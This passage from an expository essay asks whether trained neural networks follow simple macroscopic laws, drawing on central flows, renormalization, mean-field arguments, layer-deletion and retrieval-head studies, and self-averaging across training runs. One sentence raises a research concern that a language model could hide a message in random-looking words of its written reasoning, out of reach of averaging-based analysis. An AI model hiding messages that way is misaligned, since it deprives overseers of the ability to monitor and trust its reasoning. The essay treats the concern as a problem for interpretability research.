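Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, tested how much averaging is necessary. They used a small network with two steep directions and a second set of equations that tracks the swings from step to step. At any one moment, the swings lie along a single line, but the central flow predicts a spread over both directions. On a scale where 0 means identical and values near 1 mean very different, the distance between the swings and this prediction was 0.69 for a single step and 0.06 after averaging over 250 steps. Regis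 and Chewi also derived central flows for Adam and AdamW, two widely used refinements of gradient descent.

The approximation loses some detail. *Edge Flow* (2026) points out that the central flow holds the sharpness exactly at the threshold and so misses its initial overshoot. When there are several steep directions, the real sharpness also settles somewhat above 2/η.

A more serious limitation is that the central flow assumes every step uses all the training data, while in practice each step uses a small batch. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) addresses why the sharpness of the full loss then stays below 2/η. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), in the basic form of batch training, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient settles at 2/η on average, instead of the sharpness. A central flow may well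 exist for this case, but Cohen and colleagues leave finding it as an open problem.

The central flow removes the swings, but w still has one entry for every weight, so even where the flow is accurate, it isn't a law in a few variables. The only simple macroscopic law here is that the sharpness hovers near 2/η, and we can infer little from this about what the network has learned. This law also depends on the sharpness tending to rise during training, which Cohen and colleagues describe as theoretically unexplained.

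### Data without a gap

The slow movement that remains after averaging might also have a gap in timescales, with some patterns in the data learned quickly and the rest much later. Patterns in natural data generally don't seem to divide this cleanly.

In very wide networks, the learning operator K can stay almost constant during training because the internal features barely change, a regime called lazy training. With a squared-error loss, the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ then falls as e^(−λt), so each eigenvalue sets a time scale of 1/λ. A gap in the spectrum would separate patterns that the network learns quickly from those it learns slowly.

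K belongs to a family of operators called kernels. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) write in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* that for many kernels and many real datasets, the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to a power of k. If that power is −1.5, the tenth eigenvalue is only 15% larger than the eleventh, and the hundredth is only 1.5% larger than the next. In the four-state example, by contrast, the difference between the pairs lasts about 80 times as long as the imbalance within them.

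The amount of data doesn't create a gap either. In the simplest case that Peraza Coppola and colleagues consider, a network trained on P examples learns the fraction λ/(λ + κ/P) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ, where κ is the level of noise in training. The network learns patterns with λ well above κ/P almost fully, and those with λ well below it hardly at all. If the kth eigenvalue is k^(−1.5), doubling the data increases the number of patterns with λ above κ/P by about 59%, whether the network started with a thousand examples or a billion.

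A power law has no preferred scale, so the lack of a gap may lead to a simple law, as it does at a critical point. The power-law loss curves of trained networks fit this idea. Peraza Coppola and colleagues developed a form of renormalization that removes the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues and rescales the others. They applied it to networks that depart slightly from lazy training and found that the effect of the departure fades as the data grows. This result doesn't hold if the function to be learned depends too heavily on patterns with small eigenvalues.

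These results don't cover networks whose features change substantially during training. Defining scale is a more basic difficulty. In a magnet, distance is an obvious way to order details from fine to coarse, but Peraza Coppola and colleagues note that data and neural networks have no standard definition of scale. One choice is to order patterns by eigenvalue. Charles Martin's renormalization theory instead starts from the spectra of the weight matrices.

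### Testing for separation of scales

Greenspan and colleagues propose a research programme, scale-aware interpretability, to find out whether renormalization can help explain what happens inside trained networks. Their candidates for scale include the eigenvalues of kernels, the length of a stretch of text and, in image generators that start from noise, the amount of noise remaining. They expect a useful scale to combine several of these.

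Greenspan and colleagues use "separation of scales" to mean that the fine details of a network can vary within some range without materially changing a chosen large-scale behaviour. This is somewhat different from a gap in time or length, which can produce the property, as can renormalization at a critical point. They think the property still has to be established for neural networks, and see partial evidence for it in gaps in some kernel spectra and in the many directions along which a network's internal values hardly vary. Some spectra can have gaps while others follow power laws, and a single spectrum can have both if a few large eigenvalues stand apart from a long tail.

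Low variance along a direction is weak evidence by itself that the direction is unimportant, because a rarely used direction may still matter a great deal when it is used. Greenspan and colleagues therefore propose choosing a behaviour to predict and an acceptable error, then holding fixed the coarse features that supposedly determine the behaviour while changing everything else. If the behaviour changes by more than the acceptable error, the separation of scales fails. They also suggest training networks on artificial data with a known hierarchy to check whether coarse-graining recovers it.

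The results could depend heavily on how one chooses the changes. Random changes to many small details tend to cancel, so a network could pass this test and still react strongly to one carefully chosen change. Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that covers the worst case. One of their concerns is that a language model could hide information in words of its written reasoning that look random. Averaging would remove such a message as if it were noise, even if it determined what the model did next.

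A failed test would also be hard to interpret. The researchers might have chosen the wrong scale or the wrong boundary between fine and coarse. Physics also has "dangerously irrelevant" parameters, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour, so details that seem negligible under renormalization may not be safe to ignore.

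## Many weakly coupled parts

A law can also leave out details without a gap between time scales, because the system has so many parts. If each part responds to the combined effect of many others, each of which has little effect alone, that combined effect hardly depends on what any one part is doing. For example, a star in a large galaxy moves almost as if the other stars formed a smooth cloud of mass. Physicists call such a smooth background a mean field.

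Suppose 10,000 people in a concert hall decide every second whether to clap. Each claps with probability g(m), where m is the share of the audience that clapped a second earlier and g is the same function for everyone. If g(m) is 0.6, the new share will typically be within about half a percentage point of 60%, because chance deviations in one direction nearly cancel those in the other. The audience as a whole therefore follows a law in one variable, in which the next value of m is g(m), give or take half a point.

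The law works because each person contributes only a ten-thousandth of m. One person's clapping doesn't noticeably change the applause the others hear, so the background stays steady. For the same reason, people's deviations remain nearly independent, which lets them cancel.

Now suppose people listen only to their three nearest neighbours and clap if all three clapped a second earlier. If half the audience is clapping and the clappers are scattered at random, about one person in eight will clap next. If the clappers fill the left half of the hall, almost half the audience will clap next. The current share m no longer determines the next one, because three neighbours are too few to average over and each has a large effect.

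### Strong interactions and simple laws

Many systems obey simple laws even though their parts interact strongly. In *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?*, the philosopher Michael Strevens tries to explain how this can happen. If parts influence each other only weakly, as Simon and Ando's groups do, one can work out what each part does in the short run by treating its surroundings as fixed, and then add up the results. But a collision can completely change a gas molecule's speed and direction, and a fox can kill a rabbit. One can predict very little about what will happen to a particular rabbit over a week by treating its surroundings as fixed.

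At any given instant, any one molecule or rabbit is unlikely to be in such an encounter. In this sense, we can treat interactions between molecules as very weak when deriving the gas law. But over any period that matters for the gas as a whole, a molecule collides so often that its path depends heavily on the other molecules.

Strevens calls the standard way of handling these systems enion probability analysis, where "enion" is his word for an individual part, such as a molecule or an animal. It assigns each part a probability for each thing the part might do, and then adds up the parts to obtain a law for the population. This requires two assumptions:

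- The probabilities depend only on macroscopic quantities, such as the number of foxes.
- The outcomes for different parts are statistically independent, so that learning what happened to one doesn't change the probabilities for another.

In Strevens's main example, each rabbit has a 25% chance of being eaten each month, and every surviving female then has two young on average. Of 100 rabbits, about 25 die and 75 survive. Half of the survivors are female, and these females have about 75 young, so the population grows to 150. A large population therefore grows by 50% a month, whatever happens to any particular rabbit.

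More generally, if the chance of death is d, a population of n rabbits becomes 2(1 − d)n. The law still holds if d depends on the number of foxes, since that number is itself a macroscopic variable. Random variation matters less as the population grows. Among 100 rabbits, the number of deaths typically differs from 25 by about 4, or 4% of the population. Among 10,000, it typically differs from 2,500 by about 43, or 0.4%.

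### How the rabbit law fails

Suppose instead that all the rabbits live in one warren, and each month there is a 25% chance that foxes find it and eat them all. Each rabbit's chance of dying is still 25%, and the average outcome for 100 rabbits is still 150. But the actual outcome is either 0 or about 200, and a larger warren would be no more predictable.

Much weaker correlations also do damage. If p is each rabbit's chance of dying and c is the correlation between the fates of any two rabbits, the variance of the share that dies is

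p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)c]

for N rabbits. The first term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but the second approaches c. With 10,000 rabbits and a correlation of only 0.01, the share that dies typically differs from 25% by more than 4 percentage points, ten times as much as if the deaths were independent. Having a million rabbits would barely reduce this.

The law also fails if a rabbit's chance of dying depends on which foxes it is likely to meet. Suppose 50 of the 100 rabbits live in a meadow with foxes, where half of them die each month, and the other 50 live in a meadow without foxes. About 25 rabbits still die in the first month, and the population still grows to 150. But the first meadow now has 50 rabbits and the second has 100. If no rabbit moves, the total after another month is 50 + 200 = 250, whereas the law predicts 225. Predicting the total now requires knowing how many rabbits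 live in each meadow.

If the rabbits spread evenly over both meadows before each month begins, the law holds again. Strevens allows the probabilities to depend on some individual differences, such as health and age, which he thinks need not prevent us from deriving a law. But the probabilities can't depend on where each rabbit and fox starts.

### Why colliding coins can be independent

This requirement seems unreasonable, since a rabbit may die because it starts the day in the wrong place. Strevens responds by defining the probability for a whole class of similar cases, then arguing that its value hardly depends on how the starting conditions are distributed within that class.

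A coin toss shows how this works. Suppose a coin starts heads up, spins for exactly one second, and lands heads if it completes an even number of half-turns. The outcome then switches each time the speed increases by half a turn per second, so the range from 15 to 25 turns per second contains 20 narrow bands of speed that alternate between heads and tails. If someone's tosses vary across this range, about half will land heads, whether the person tends towards fast or slow tosses. To change that proportion, the person would have to favour particular bands and avoid the ones next to them.

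Strevens calls a process microconstant if every small range of starting conditions contains about the same proportion that lead to a given outcome. If the fates of rabbits are microconstant, about a quarter of the starting positions in any small region lead to death, so the exact distribution of the rabbits doesn't matter as long as it is reasonably smooth. The two meadows violate this condition because the proportion that lead to death is one half throughout one meadow and zero throughout the other.

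He defends independence with the example of two coins that collide in mid-air. Each axis of a chart shows the starting speed of one coin, and a point is grey if the coins land the same way up. Without a collision, the chart looks like a chessboard. Any small region larger than a few squares is half grey, so knowing how one coin landed doesn't help in guessing how the other landed.

If the collision replaces each speed with a weighted sum of the two, it tilts and stretches the chessboard but generally leaves every small region half grey. More complicated collisions bend the pattern, but the proportion stays about the same because most physical processes are close to linear over very small ranges. So the coins affect each other's motion without making their outcomes statistically dependent.

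The argument would fail if a collision stretched the squares until they were no longer small. According to Strevens, this doesn't happen when collisions amplify small differences in speed, as they do in chaotic systems. This sensitivity to small differences therefore helps make the population predictable, even though it makes an individual's fate hard to predict.

It is much less clear that real populations meet these conditions. Strevens leaves the arguments that they do to his book *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), and concedes that applying the near-linearity condition to predators and prey is largely "a matter of faith". *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos* calls the book's derivations sketchy, especially for rabbits, and expresses doubt that rabbit behaviour follows laws precise enough to derive a population law from. Werndl's *Book review* (2010) raises more technical objections. According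 to Filomeno's *Recensione di Strevens, Bigger than chaos* (2014), Werndl suggests that these objections undermine the book's main arguments, or at least the wide range of application that Strevens promises. Filomeno accepts that some of the proofs are incomplete but still considers the project an original advance.

Strevens's account shows that strong interactions and simple laws can in principle coexist if something keeps mixing the parts. A trained network has no obvious counterpart to this mixing when it processes a text. Its components have fixed positions and weights, and training adjusted them together. One component may always depend on the same few others, as if every rabbit met the same fox each day. Researchers can test this by removing components and seeing what changes.

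### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied eight language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights and 12 to 48 layers. They either removed one layer or swapped two adjacent layers, without any retraining. A layer here means a whole block, including both its attention part and its feedforward part.

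The models retained 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the middle layers did the least harm, and swapping two of them generally did less harm than deleting one. The first layer was an exception in every model. Deleting it or swapping it with the second layer made the predictions extremely uncertain. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as harmful.

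A similar experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely increased the prediction error.

This robustness comes partly from the architecture, because deleting a layer removes only one term from the residual stream's running sum. Earlier work, which the Tuned Lens paper cites, found that image-recognition networks tolerate the loss of a layer if they have this kind of addition, but not otherwise.

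A small effect on the output could mean that the middle layers are weakly coupled, or that another component can do the same job. The following table compares three simple systems, each with a normal output of 1.

| System | Output without A | Output without A and B | Does B change when A is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are two of 100 parts that each add 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | No |
| A and B do the same job, and either is enough | 1 | 0 | No |
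| B is normally off and replaces A if A is missing | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Only the first system has the kind of weak coupling that a mean-field law requires. The second is redundant. In the third, removing A alone does not change the output, even though A completely determines what B does. Telling these systems apart requires removing several parts at once or measuring how the remaining parts respond.

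### Compensation between layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured these responses in a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a certain person played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output for other prompts. They then measured the score of the token the model had originally ranked first, and how much each later layer contributed to that score.

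Later layers often compensated when McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, so disabling a layer that directly contributes 1 point would lower the final score by only about 0.3. The size of the disabled layer's contribution was most closely related to the later layers' response at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variation.

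Two mechanisms produced the response. In some cases, a later attention layer increased its contribution. In others, later feedforward layers that had been lowering the favoured token's score lowered it less once the score had dropped. The second mechanism was more important deeper in the network, and at layer 23 it accounted for almost all of the response.

This compensation is a form of coupling, since the later layers change what they do when an earlier one is missing. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined most closely, one later attention layer responded strongly and the others hardly changed, which is why they describe the layers as relatively loosely coupled. But this coupling consists of a few strong links, and averaging works much better with many weak ones.

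Disabling a layer puts a network in a state it never encounters in normal use, so the response might be irrelevant to how the network usually works. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found strong coupling without disabling anything. They recorded what each layer added to the residual stream for about 100,000 tokens of text and compared the directions of these additions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

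In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to oppose each other. The average similarity was about −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. By comparison, independent random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of the Llama model that Patrawala and colleagues studied most closely, typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. If two adjacent additions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

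To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, they scaled the first layer's contribution before it reached the second. The second layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of that contribution. When they removed it entirely, the second layer often added something in the direction of the missing contribution, and this effect was strongest in the early layers.

The second layer's response was also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how it would respond to a small change along each of the main directions in the first layer's output. It almost completely cancelled changes along some directions and amplified others by about half. They suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context. They didn't test this idea directly, but the selectivity itself is hard to explain if the second layer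 responds only to an average background.

Training creates this coupling. OLMo 7B's developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training. In these copies, the opposition was absent 5% of the way through, began to appear by 21%, and grew stronger after that. It did not appear in GPT-2, one of the two model families that Lad and colleagues used in their deletion tests. GPT-2's tolerance for missing layers is therefore weak evidence of how strongly adjacent layers interact in newer models.

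Networks also have rather few layers for a mean-field argument. Even if the deviations of 32 layers were independent, they would cancel much less completely than those of 10,000 people clapping. Attention heads are more promising in this respect, because a language model often has a thousand or more.

### Retrieval heads

If a network's attention heads were weakly coupled and broadly similar, the damage from removing some of them would depend on how many were removed and hardly at all on which ones. But for tasks that require finding information in a long text, the damage depends heavily on which heads are removed.

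The usual test is to hide a short passage (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask the model a question that can be answered only from the needle. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that a particular group of attention heads is largely responsible for the ability to find the needle. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, they scored each head by how often it performed a copy-and-paste operation while the model wrote its answer, and called those above a threshold retrieval heads. These typically make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026).

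Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, extended the search to six models from the Qwen and Gemma families that process both text and images. Answering from a picture involves no copying of text, so they instead measured each head's attention from the question to the needle. They then subtracted the head's attention to the needle when "N/A" replaced the question, because some heads attend more to certain positions whatever the question. Between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total score, depending on the model and the task.

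Li and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has more than 1,100 heads, and tested the model on questions about long documents and slide decks.

| Heads disabled | Score on long documents | Score on slide decks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 71.2% |
| Randomly chosen | 32.2% | 52.6% |
| Retrieval heads | 5.7% | 8.9% |

Disabling random heads did some damage, but disabling the retrieval heads did far more. In the needle tests, the difference remained when Li and colleagues chose the random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads. Blocking only the paths that carried information from the needle to the question and the answer also did substantial damage. This suggests that the retrieval heads matter because they pass on this information, and that disabling them doesn't just disrupt the model in general.

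Many of these heads keep their role when developers train a model further. Of the 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that scored highest for text retrieval, 46 were also among the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, the text-only model that preceded it. At least in these models, heads aren't interchangeable the way molecules in a gas are, so a theory of long-context recall has to distinguish between them.

Even so, retrieval heads can partly replace one another. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identified the heads that were retrieving information at each step of an answer by Llama 3.1 8B and disabled them in increasing numbers. Other heads began to retrieve information in their place. Once five or more were disabled, the replacements included, on average, between 4.5 and 7 of the 20 heads that most often retrieve information. But with 20 of the model's 1,024 heads disabled at each step, accuracy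 on the needle test still fell from 100% to zero.

These results don't rule out a simple law for the average loss. Most tokens in ordinary text can probably be predicted without finding a particular sentence thousands of words earlier, so a failure that ruins recall might change the average only slightly. Removing certain other components does ruin ordinary prediction, however, and in some language models removing a single weight is enough to do so.

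Redundancy can hide this dependence. When Li and colleagues disabled the top 1% of heads, about a dozen, Qwen3-VL-8B kept considerable ability to find the needle, but it lost almost all of that ability when they disabled the top 5%. Someone who removed the heads one at a time could easily have concluded that none of them was important.

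## Self-averaging and its failure under heavy tails

When people in a concert hall respond to the audience as a whole, the share who clap is self-averaging, because chance deviations cancel more completely in a larger audience. To define self-averaging exactly, let O be a quantity measured in a system of size N, such as the magnetization of a magnet or the test loss of a network. Samples of the same size differ in their random details, so O varies from one sample to another. Its relative variance is

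R = Var(O)/E(O)²,

where E(O) is the average over all samples and Var(O) is the variance. Wiseman and Domany (1998), in *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling*, call a system self-averaging if R approaches zero as the system grows. One very large sample then represents all the others. If R levels off above zero, a large sample is no more representative than a small one. The square root of R gives the typical deviation as a fraction of the average, so samples with R = 0.01 typically differ from the average by about 10%.

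### Sums of a million terms

The simplest case is a sum of N independent terms. If each term has mean m and standard deviation s, the sum has mean Nm and variance Ns², so R = s²/(Nm²). For an exponential distribution, which describes the waiting times between random events, s equals m, so the sum of a million such terms typically differs from its mean by 0.1%, and the sum of a hundred million by 0.01%.

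This calculation requires a finite variance, which a heavy-tailed distribution can lack. Suppose the terms are all greater than 1 and their density is proportional to x^(−α). The chance that a term exceeds x is then x^(−(α−1)). About one term in N exceeds N^(1/(α−1)), so the largest of N terms is typically of that order. The variance is infinite if α is 3 or less, and the mean is infinite if α is 2 or less. The following table shows the effect on sums of a million terms.

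| Distribution of the terms | Typical largest term | Typical sum | Typical variation in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 1 | 14 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Power law with α = 2.5 | 13,000 | 3 million | about 1% |
| Power law with α = 1.5 | 2 trillion | 3.5 trillion | more than tenfold |

In the first row, no single term contributes much to the sum. *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* notes that the largest of N exponentially distributed terms grows only as the logarithm of N, while the sum grows in proportion to N.

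With α = 2.5, the variance is infinite, so R is no longer a useful measure. The sum's fluctuations still shrink relative to its mean, but more slowly. *Random search for a dark resonance* (2016) states a generalized central limit theorem in which the deviations grow as N^(1/(α−1)) when α is between 2 and 3. Here that is N^(2/3), so relative to the mean they shrink as N^(−1/3). Making the sum ten times more precise therefore takes a thousand times as many terms, compared with a hundred times as many when the variance is finite. *Statistics of quantum transmission in one dimension with broad disorder* (2007) calls this "self-averaging with anomalous fluctuations". The fluctuations are also lopsided, because one huge term can push the sum far above its mean but no comparable term can pull it far below.

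With α = 1.5, the largest term and the sum both grow as N², so adding more terms doesn't make the sum self-averaging. A quarter of all samples have a sum below 1.2 trillion, and another quarter have one above 15 trillion. *Freezing transition of the random bond RNA model* gives a formula for how unevenly the terms contribute. The squares of the terms' shares of the sum add up to 2 − α on average, for large N and any α between 1 and 2. The largest share is always at least as big as this sum of squares, so at α = 1.5 the largest term accounts for at least half of the sum on average, whether there are a million terms or a trillion.

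At exactly α = 2, the largest term's share shrinks only as about 1/ln N, so it is still roughly 7% with a million terms and 5% with a billion. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) proposes that the best-trained network layers have spectra close to this boundary.

Real quantities usually have a largest possible value, which makes their variance finite. But if a sample is too small to contain values near that limit, its sum behaves much as if there were no limit.

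### Disordered critical points

A quantity can also fail to self-average without any extreme values, if distant parts of the system vary together. Magnets with randomly placed defects are a more realistic example of this than the rabbits that all lived in one warren.

Wiseman and Domany attribute the usual argument for self-averaging to Brout. A large magnet can be divided into n blocks that are nearly independent because each is much wider than the correlation length. The magnetization of the whole is the average of the blocks' magnetizations, so R falls as 1/n. Doubling the width of a three-dimensional magnet multiplies n by eight and so reduces R to an eighth of its value.

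At the critical temperature, a magnet's correlation length is as large as the magnet itself. *Random polymers and delocalization transitions* explains that the magnet then can't be divided into nearly independent blocks. A larger magnet has larger correlated regions, but not more of them.

Wiseman and Domany simulated a three-dimensional Ising model in which each cell had a 20% chance of being empty. They used grids from 4 to 64 cells wide, with 1,479 random samples at the largest size and thousands at each smaller size. At the critical temperature, R for the susceptibility, which measures how strongly a magnet responds to a magnetic field, approached 0.156. Samples therefore typically differed from the average by almost 40%, and larger samples differed as much as smaller ones. For the magnetization, R approached 0.055, a typical difference of about 23%. If Brout's argument had held, R would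 have been 64 times smaller on grids 64 cells wide than on grids 16 cells wide.

Most of this variation comes from differences in the temperature at which each sample's susceptibility peaks. Wiseman and Domany (1998) located these peaks in *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems*. The peak temperatures move closer together as the samples grow, but the range of temperatures over which the susceptibility changes shrinks at the same rate. Any fixed temperature near the critical one is therefore well above the peak for some samples and well below it for others. When they measured each sample at its own peak, the fluctuations were about 70 times smaller, although they still didn't vanish with size. Adding the peak temperature to the description thus recovered most of the predictability, much as adding K did for the network with two weights.

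Not all disordered magnets behave this way at their critical point. If the defects are irrelevant in the renormalization sense, R does approach zero, but slowly. Wiseman and Domany simulated a two-dimensional example in which doubling the width reduced R by about 30%, compared with a 75% reduction away from the critical point.

Weak coupling doesn't guarantee self-averaging either. *Canonical equilibrium of mean-field O(n) models in the presence of random fields* (2025) examines magnets in which every part interacts equally with every other, so each pair interacts very weakly. A random local field acts on each part. Near the critical temperature, R increased with N for both the magnetization and the susceptibility in the systems studied.

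### Extreme couplings in a spin glass

When parts interact, a heavy tail can matter even if a simple sum of the same random numbers would self-average well. *A Sharp Universality Dichotomy for the Free Energy of Spherical Spin Glasses* (Kim, 2026) proves exactly when this happens in one family of models.

A spherical spin glass has N variables whose squares add up to N. Its energy H is a sum over every possible group of p variables, divided by N^((p−1)/2). Each term in the sum is the product of the variables in the group, multiplied by a random number called a coupling. The macroscopic quantity of interest is the free energy, (1/N) log⟨e^(βH)⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over all possible values of the variables and β is larger at lower temperatures.

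If the couplings follow a bell curve, the free energy of a large system is practically the same in every sample. Now suppose the couplings are independent and have a density that falls as x^(−α). The outcome depends on how α compares with 2p + 1:

- **α above 2p + 1:** The free energy approaches the same value as for bell-curve couplings with the same variance. Physicists call this Gaussian universality, and earlier work had already established it.
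- **α below 2p + 1:** A few extreme couplings determine the free energy, which remains random however large the system is. Kim divides the energy by a larger power of N in this case, since otherwise it would grow too fast.
- **α equal to 2p + 1:** The largest coupling and the mass of ordinary ones can both matter. The formula then keeps the largest coupling as a separate random term and treats the rest as if they followed a bell curve.

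A rough calculation explains the threshold. There are about N^p couplings, so the largest is of order N^(p/(α−1)). If the p variables attached to this coupling each equal √(N/p) and all others are zero, their product is of order N^(p/2), and dividing by N^((p−1)/2) gives an energy of order √N times the coupling. The best arrangement for all the ordinary couplings together has an energy of order N. The energy from the largest coupling can match this only if the coupling is at least of order √N, which requires p/(α−1) ≥ ½, or α ≤ 2p + 1.

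For p = 2, the threshold is 5. Couplings with α = 4 have finite variance, so a sum of a million of their absolute values varies by only about 0.1% or less. Yet the free energy of a spin glass with these couplings doesn't self-average, because the variables can concentrate on the largest coupling. A plain sum gives every term the same weight, so an extreme value must be much larger to dominate.

We therefore can't tell from the tail exponent alone whether a heavy tail prevents a simple law. We also need to know how the macroscopic quantity depends on the parts. Kim's theorem doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because their weights are not independent, but it is a reason not to treat a finite variance as sufficient.

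### Loss and accuracy across training runs

A training run of a neural network corresponds to a sample. Two runs with the same architecture, data and settings still differ in their random initial weights and usually in the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these random choices. If a quantity self-averages over seeds, its spread between runs should shrink towards zero as networks grow. Most experiments repeat training at only one size, so they can show that the spread is small but not that it shrinks.

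In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and tested each network on the same 10,000 images. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, which at the time was enough to separate leading methods.

Almost all of this spread came from the limited number of test images. Jordan split the images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs were only 0.02 points more accurate than average. The networks' errors on different images were nearly independent, so a lucky run had guessed right on more of the borderline images in that test. After removing this effect, Jordan estimated that the runs' accuracy on unlimited new images of the same kind would have a standard deviation of about 0.03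 points. That is 0.6% of the average error rate, so one run's accuracy on such images represents the others' very well.

The agreement was much weaker in three other situations. Networks trained for only 4 passes through the data, instead of 64, had an estimated spread of 0.52 points. A set of 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs had a spread of 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 points on sketches. Finally, Jordan fine-tuned two language models 1,000 times each on a single task. Larger models don't always vary less between runs, since the spread was 0.21 points for BERT-Base but 2.08 points for the larger BERT-Large, whose training was unstable.

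The average loss of language models also varies little between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of five runs of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.008. A difference of this size changes the probability that a model assigns to the correct next token by about 0.8% on average. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data produced almost as much variation as changing both.

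*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence across sizes. It added 45 runs to 5 existing ones, giving ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run used a dataset of about 300 billion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was broadly consistent between runs of the same size, except that two of the ten largest models had sudden spikes in their loss during training and ended with unusually low scores. Ten runs per size are too few to tell how the risk of such a failure changes with size, but the risk was still present at 410 million weights.

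Training runs with similar average scores often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, it was about 0.5. If a test has four options and the runs choose each equally often, two runs with this level of agreement give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. One run's accuracy can therefore be typical of the others even when many of its answers differ from theirs, and similar scores don't show that the runs learned the same internal features.

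How well one run represents the others also depends on the test. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion weights, varying the initial weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. When a test's scores varied more between runs, they also tended to fluctuate more late in a single run. On a set of difficult science questions, for example, accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 saved versions of a model. One run can therefore give a rough estimate of the spread between runs.

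Further training on a narrow task can produce larger differences between runs, as it did with BERT-Large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed moved the score on a 1,000-question test about twice as much as the choice of questions would. But in Jordan's image classifier, nearly all the variation between runs came from the choice of test images.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

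Late fluctuations in a single run can't show whether other runs ended with very different results. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found such differences between runs for several abilities. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 runs at each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed a high group and a low group, with few in between.

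This can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The share of runs that learned to add longer numbers mostly rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped once successful runs became the larger group. Someone who trained one model at each size might see steady or abrupt improvement, depending on the seeds. Networks with a single layer never succeeded, however wide they were, so there was also a real threshold. But some runs succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did.

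Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights and continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. So the groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, rather than in how much it knew.

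These groups also appeared in the loss on the test questions. That loss can change gradually, so strict scoring, which can create an artificial gap between success and failure, doesn't explain them. Across the same runs, the distribution of loss on the training data had a single, nearly symmetric peak. A law for the average loss could therefore hold in every run while a particular ability was present in only some of them.

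The effect of model size depends on the ability. With 10% questions in the data, all runs of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 25% or more. But in an experiment on turning English statements into questions, scores varied more among larger models. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences designed to reveal which grammatical rule they had learned. Most six-layer models applied the correct rule consistently and scored 100%, but some consistently applied a wrong rule and scored zero.

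When runs split this way, with a fraction q succeeding with the same score and the rest scoring zero, the relative variance is R = (1 − q)/q. At q = ½, R is 1, so the standard deviation equals the average, and no run gets the average score. A larger network reduces R, and so improves self-averaging, only if it makes success more likely. Predicting this kind of ability therefore requires an estimate of q, and one run provides very little information about q. Even with 80 runs, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

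## Symmetry and interchangeable parts

Symmetry helps make laws simple by limiting the variables they can contain. Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, also help because they often give rise to quantities that never change.

In the concert hall, an audience of 100 can clap or stay silent in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30. If everyone responds to the whole audience in the same way, swapping two people has no effect on the applause that follows. That applause can therefore depend only on the number of people clapping, which has 101 possible values. An audience whose members respond only to their nearest neighbours lacks this symmetry.

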